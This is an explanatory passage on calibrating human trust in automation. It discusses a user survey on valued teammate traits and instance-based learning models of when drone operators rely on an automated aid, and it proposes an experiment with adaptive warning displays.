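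*Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) proposes that agents should estimate when a person trusts them too much and try to correct this. For instance, a drone might ask the operator to look at the camera image herself before a risky turn. An agent could do this whether or not it makes decisions the way people do, but a very human-like agent would probably need to do it more often.

#### What users say they value

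Most people don't rate human-likeness highly when researchers ask what makes a machine a good teammate. Blaha and Morris report a survey in which over 1,100 users of smart technology rated the importance of 116 traits from 1 to 7. The researchers sorted the traits into seven groups, and median ratings ranged from 5.90 for being reliable, competent and communicative to 4.47 for building human-like relationships.

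The top-rated group of traits included responding the same way under the same conditions at different times. This favours the rival view, and an IBL agent would often not respond so consistently. However, the bottom group included traits such as looking human and making people feel appreciated, so its low rating is mainly evidence against surface resemblance. The survey doesn't show that people dislike agents that reason as they do.

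A rating of 4.47 is also above the middle of the scale, and people who cared more about human-like relationships were more likely to see their devices as teammates than as tools. People can also say that a voice doesn't matter to them and still trust a talking car more, just as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study didn't mention the position of the stockings, even though it affected their choices.

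### Predicting the operator's reliance

A cognitive model may be more useful for simulating a drone's operator than for controlling the drone. In *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation* (2020), Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues used instance-based learning to simulate how people learn when to rely on an automated aid. They compared the model with 16 people who searched aerial images for a target. Before each search, people chose whether to get an arrow from the automated aid or a human commander. The aid's arrow appeared immediately and was right 70 percent of the time, while the commander's took five seconds to appear but was always right.

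People could see in advance when the aid was likely to fail. Its arrow was wrong if its data was more than 24 hours old or came from only one sensor. In some rounds people saw only the age of the data or only the number of sensors, and in others they saw both.

Each instance in the model's memory records the information on the screen, the choice of helper, whether the aid was right and how long the search took. The model chooses the helper with the shorter blended search time and has no separate component for trust. The researchers started it with three invented memories and left all its settings at their defaults, so a good match with people would be fairly impressive.

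The model matched people well when both pieces of information were available. With only one, it was worse than people at saving the commander for cases in which the aid would fail. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, give averages for the model from which its reliance in right and wrong cases follows:

| Information shown | Model chose the aid when it was right | Model chose the aid when it was wrong |
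|---|---|---|
| Age of data | 79% | 55% |
| Number of sensors | 76% | 47% |
| Both | 96% | 49% |

Showing both pieces of information improved calibration by widening the gap, but nearly all of the improvement came from accepting more correct arrows. The model still chose the aid in about half the cases where it would fail, although the screen then contained everything needed to avoid this. A fixed rule would do much better here. The model probably makes these errors because it generalises from similar cases. It treats data that is 25 hours old almost the same as data that is 23 hours old, so its memories of success carry over to a case on the wrong side of the limit.

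People and the model also overestimated the aid, rating it between 74 and 82 percent reliable. This may partly reflect the cases they saw, since they saw the aid fail only when they had chosen it, and they tended to choose it in cases where it worked. The aid was right in 77 to 82 percent of the searches for which the model chose it, so the model's estimate was fair for those searches.

#### Simulated failures and better displays

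Lebiere and colleagues then used the model to predict how failures would affect reliance. They made the aid fail in an extra 7 percent of searches. When these failures were spread evenly, the model chose the commander 8 to 12 percentage points more often. When the same number of failures came in the first third of the session, the increase was 7 to 9 points larger. Failures concentrated in the middle had about the same effect as evenly spread ones, so the model predicts that early failures reduce reliance on the aid the most.

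Its predictions about what people would say are less clear because the paper's text and table contradict each other. The text says that early failures lowered the model's estimate of the aid's reliability, but the table shows the estimate slightly higher than before.

When the aid performed better than normal in the first third, the model relied on it more, mainly in cases where the aid usually failed. A human-like voice that raised trust in the first few flights might have a similar effect, though nobody has tested this with the model.

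The order in which the model received information also mattered. After practising with both the age of the data and the number of sensors, it handled a display showing only one of them better than if it had started with that display. When it chose the commander, the aid would have failed in about 65 to 74 percent of cases, up from just under 50 percent. Practice with only one piece of information had the opposite effect at first, and the model then accepted the aid in almost 60 percent of the cases where the aid failed. If people learn in the same way, trainers should show new operators as much information as possible early on.

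All these predictions come from simulations, with 20 runs of the model for each condition. Lebiere and colleagues propose using such a model to adjust how much information an aid displays to each operator, so that she relies on it appropriately. They didn't build or test an aid that does this, so there is no evidence yet that it would improve people's calibration.

This would be fairly easy to test. The model could track an operator's experience with the drone and predict, for each decision, whether she was about to accept a bad one given the warning signs on her screen. When it predicted that she was, the display would draw her attention to the old data or the missing sensor. A second group of operators would see the same warning equally often but at random times. If the model helped, the first group should accept fewer wrong decisions than the second without rejecting more right ones. The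 drone could run on any policy, including one learned end to end.
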